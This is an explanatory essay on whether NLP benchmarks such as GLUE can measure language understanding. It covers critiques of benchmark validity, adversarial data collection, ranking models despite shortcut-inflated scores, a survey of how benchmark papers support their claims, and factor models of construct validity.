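*AI and the Everything in the Whole Wide World Benchmark* argues that a benchmark score can't establish general understanding, however many tasks the benchmark includes, because every dataset is finite, specific and tied to a context. The paper compares GLUE to a museum in a *Sesame Street* picture book that is supposed to contain everything in the world, but has a door marked "Everything Else" that leads outside.

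A finite test can still be valid. A poll of 1,000 people can describe millions if the pollsters know who belongs to the population and sample from all of it. The stronger part of the argument is that GLUE's designers had no agreed list of what understanding includes, so GLUE doesn't meet those conditions.

The paper says that GLUE's tasks came from about 30 proposals, but that seems to describe SuperGLUE. The objection still applies to both benchmarks, because neither set of designers worked from a theory of understanding.

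GLUE covers only English text. The paper also criticises it for omitting pragmatics (how context affects what a speaker means) and neglecting negation, although the unscored diagnostic set does cover negation. GLUE mixes knowledge of language with knowledge of the world, so a model can fail an item because it lacks a fact.

A one-point rise in an average across tasks is also hard to interpret, because its importance depends on which task improved and what the model will be used for. Kiri Wagstaff, whom the paper quotes, noted that 80% accuracy might be enough for classifying irises but not for deciding which mushrooms to eat.

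The paper accepts that benchmarks are useful for specific, well-defined tasks. A score on SST-2 is fairly direct evidence that a model can classify opinions in film reviews. For broader abilities, the paper recommends other methods, including error analysis and systematic test suites such as CheckList.

### Bowman and Dahl's case for better ordinary tests

Bowman and Dahl agree that benchmarking is broken, but they think ordinary tests, whose training and test items come from the same source, can be repaired. They set four criteria, which the last column of the table applies to GLUE.

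| Criterion | What it requires | GLUE |
|---|---|---|
| Validity | Items cover the full range of language in the domain, and shortcuts can't produce near-human scores | BERT scored well on MNLI while failing on HANS |
| Reliable labels | Designers remove mistakes and handle real disagreement | All five annotators agreed on only 58.2% of MNLI pairs |
| Statistical power | The test can detect differences that matter | Three accuracy tasks are too small to detect one point in the example above |
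| Social bias | The benchmark doesn't reward harmful biases | The average includes no separate penalty for bias |

They know of no simple test for validity. But if a benchmark is fully valid, a clear improvement on it should come with a similar improvement on any other valid test of the same task and kind of text. If two tests of the same task and kind of text clearly rank models differently, at least one of the tests has a problem.

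A popular alternative is to collect items that current models get wrong. Bowman and Dahl call this "neither necessary nor sufficient to create a useful benchmark". It can remove items that test skills the filtering model already has, even if those skills are essential to the task. It can also give a new model a higher score for making different mistakes rather than fewer. Suppose two models each have 90% accuracy and make independent errors. On the items that the first model gets wrong, it scores 0% and the second scores about 90%, although they are equally accurate overall. AdvGLUE's selection of items has a milder version of this problem.

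Bowman and Dahl also disagree with Linzen about tests written by experts. They consider such tests useful for diagnosing particular faults, but expect experts to overrepresent the phenomena that linguists already study. Linzen wants models to generalise as people do, while Bowman and Dahl want a broad test of one task in one kind of text.

Bowman and Dahl's approach has difficulty with rare constructions. If counterexamples to the overlap shortcut make up 0.07% of items, as in MNLI's training data, a test would need about 1.5 million items to include 1,000 of them. Bowman and Dahl suggest, among other things, letting experts add contrast sets to crowdsourced data, which could avoid the need for such a large test. The test would then no longer reflect how often such sentences occur in the original data, so the added items would need a separate score.

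### What failures can show

Low scores need to be interpreted as carefully as high ones. Linzen writes that "current deep learning systems" behave unpredictably on unfamiliar data, and cites the 2017 failures on altered reading passages. Bowman criticises this because those failures came from models older than BERT. Linzen also cites the HANS results, so the claim had more recent support in 2020, but neither result can establish how later models behave.

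Bowman calls absolute scores meaningless as measures of ability when a test contains only items that fooled a model. The same method would also give people low scores. A careful annotator who matches the majority label on 92% of items, for example, would score zero on a test made of the other 8%.

Bender and Koller argue that a model trained only on text can't learn meaning, because meaning connects language to something outside language. Bowman finds this convincing under some definitions of meaning, but points out that it implies nothing about how well a model will do on tasks carried out entirely in text. Even a perfect GLUE score couldn't show that a text-only model understands language if understanding requires that outside connection. But if understanding means responding correctly to a wide range of sentences, tests can provide evidence of it, and rewording and contrast sets provide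 more than GLUE's average score does.

Bowman worries that exaggerating failures makes other warnings less credible. A company that sees its system working well may ignore researchers who say it understands nothing, and then ignore them when they correctly say it is biased.

### Ranking models without measuring understanding

A benchmark can help people choose between models even if its scores are too high for all of them. Write model $i$'s score as $s_i=q_i+b_i$, where $q_i$ is the score it would get without shortcuts and $b_i$ is what shortcuts add. The difference between two models is then

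$$s_i-s_j=(q_i-q_j)+(b_i-b_j).$$

If shortcuts raise both models' scores equally, $b_i-b_j$ is zero and the difference between the scores is correct, although both scores are inflated. The ranking can be wrong when the models are close in quality and the weaker one gains more from shortcuts.

The GLUE-X results fit this account, since no two models more than 2.3 points apart on GLUE changed order on the new data. RoBERTa's eight-point lead over BERT on the GLUE leaderboard was therefore a good reason to try RoBERTa first, even without any claim that it understands language. Its 0.1-point lead over XLNet was too small to justify the same choice.

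### What benchmark papers report

Bean and colleagues examined how papers on newer benchmarks support their claims. They began with 46,114 papers from six leading conferences, mostly from 2018 to 2024, and found 2,189 that mentioned benchmarks and language models. They used GPT-4o mini to narrow these to 522, and 29 expert reviewers kept 445.

| What the benchmark papers did | Share |
|---|---|
| Defined the phenomenon they set out to measure | 78.2% |
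| Chose at least some items by random sampling | 17.1% |
| Used statistical tests or uncertainty estimates to compare results | 16.0% |
| Compared the benchmark with others for similar phenomena | 35.2% |
| Compared it with a more realistic setting | 31.2% |
| Presented evidence of construct validity | 53.4% |

Few of the benchmarks used statistics, which weakens generalisation from a sample, and the lack of comparisons with other tests and settings weakens extrapolation. Even a definition may not settle what a score means, because reviewers judged 47.8% of the definitions to be contested, which affects about 37% of all the benchmarks.

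These shares are approximate. Two reviewers independently assessed 46 of the papers, and their agreement averaged 0.524 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. On a yes/no question, that would mean agreeing about 76% of the time. The sample also omits benchmarks that companies released without publishing at these conferences.

Bean and colleagues recommend stating what a benchmark measures, testing separately for skills it isn't meant to measure, and including reworded items. They apply this advice to GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, and judge the benchmark generally valid for school maths. They are more cautious about treating its scores as a measure of logical reasoning, and suggest rewording the questions to make the results more robust.

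*Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) approaches validity through correlations between benchmarks. Tests of the same ability should agree (convergent validity), and the pattern of correlations should also distinguish them from tests of other abilities (discriminant validity). The paper starts from a latent factor model, which in its simplest form gives model $i$'s score on benchmark $j$ as

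$$x_{ij}=\lambda_j\theta_i+\varepsilon_{ij}.$$

Here $\theta_i$ is the model's unobserved ability, $\lambda_j$ is how strongly the benchmark score depends on that ability, and $\varepsilon_{ij}$ is everything else. If the scores and the ability are standardised and the $\varepsilon_{ij}$ terms are independent, the correlation between benchmarks $j$ and $k$ is $\lambda_j\lambda_k$.

However, we can't tell from a high correlation what $\theta$ is. Word overlap helps on both MNLI and Quora question pairs, so models that exploit it well could do well on both. We could then mistake the shared shortcut for a shared ability. Adding tests in which overlap is misleading, such as HANS and PAWS, would help to separate the two.
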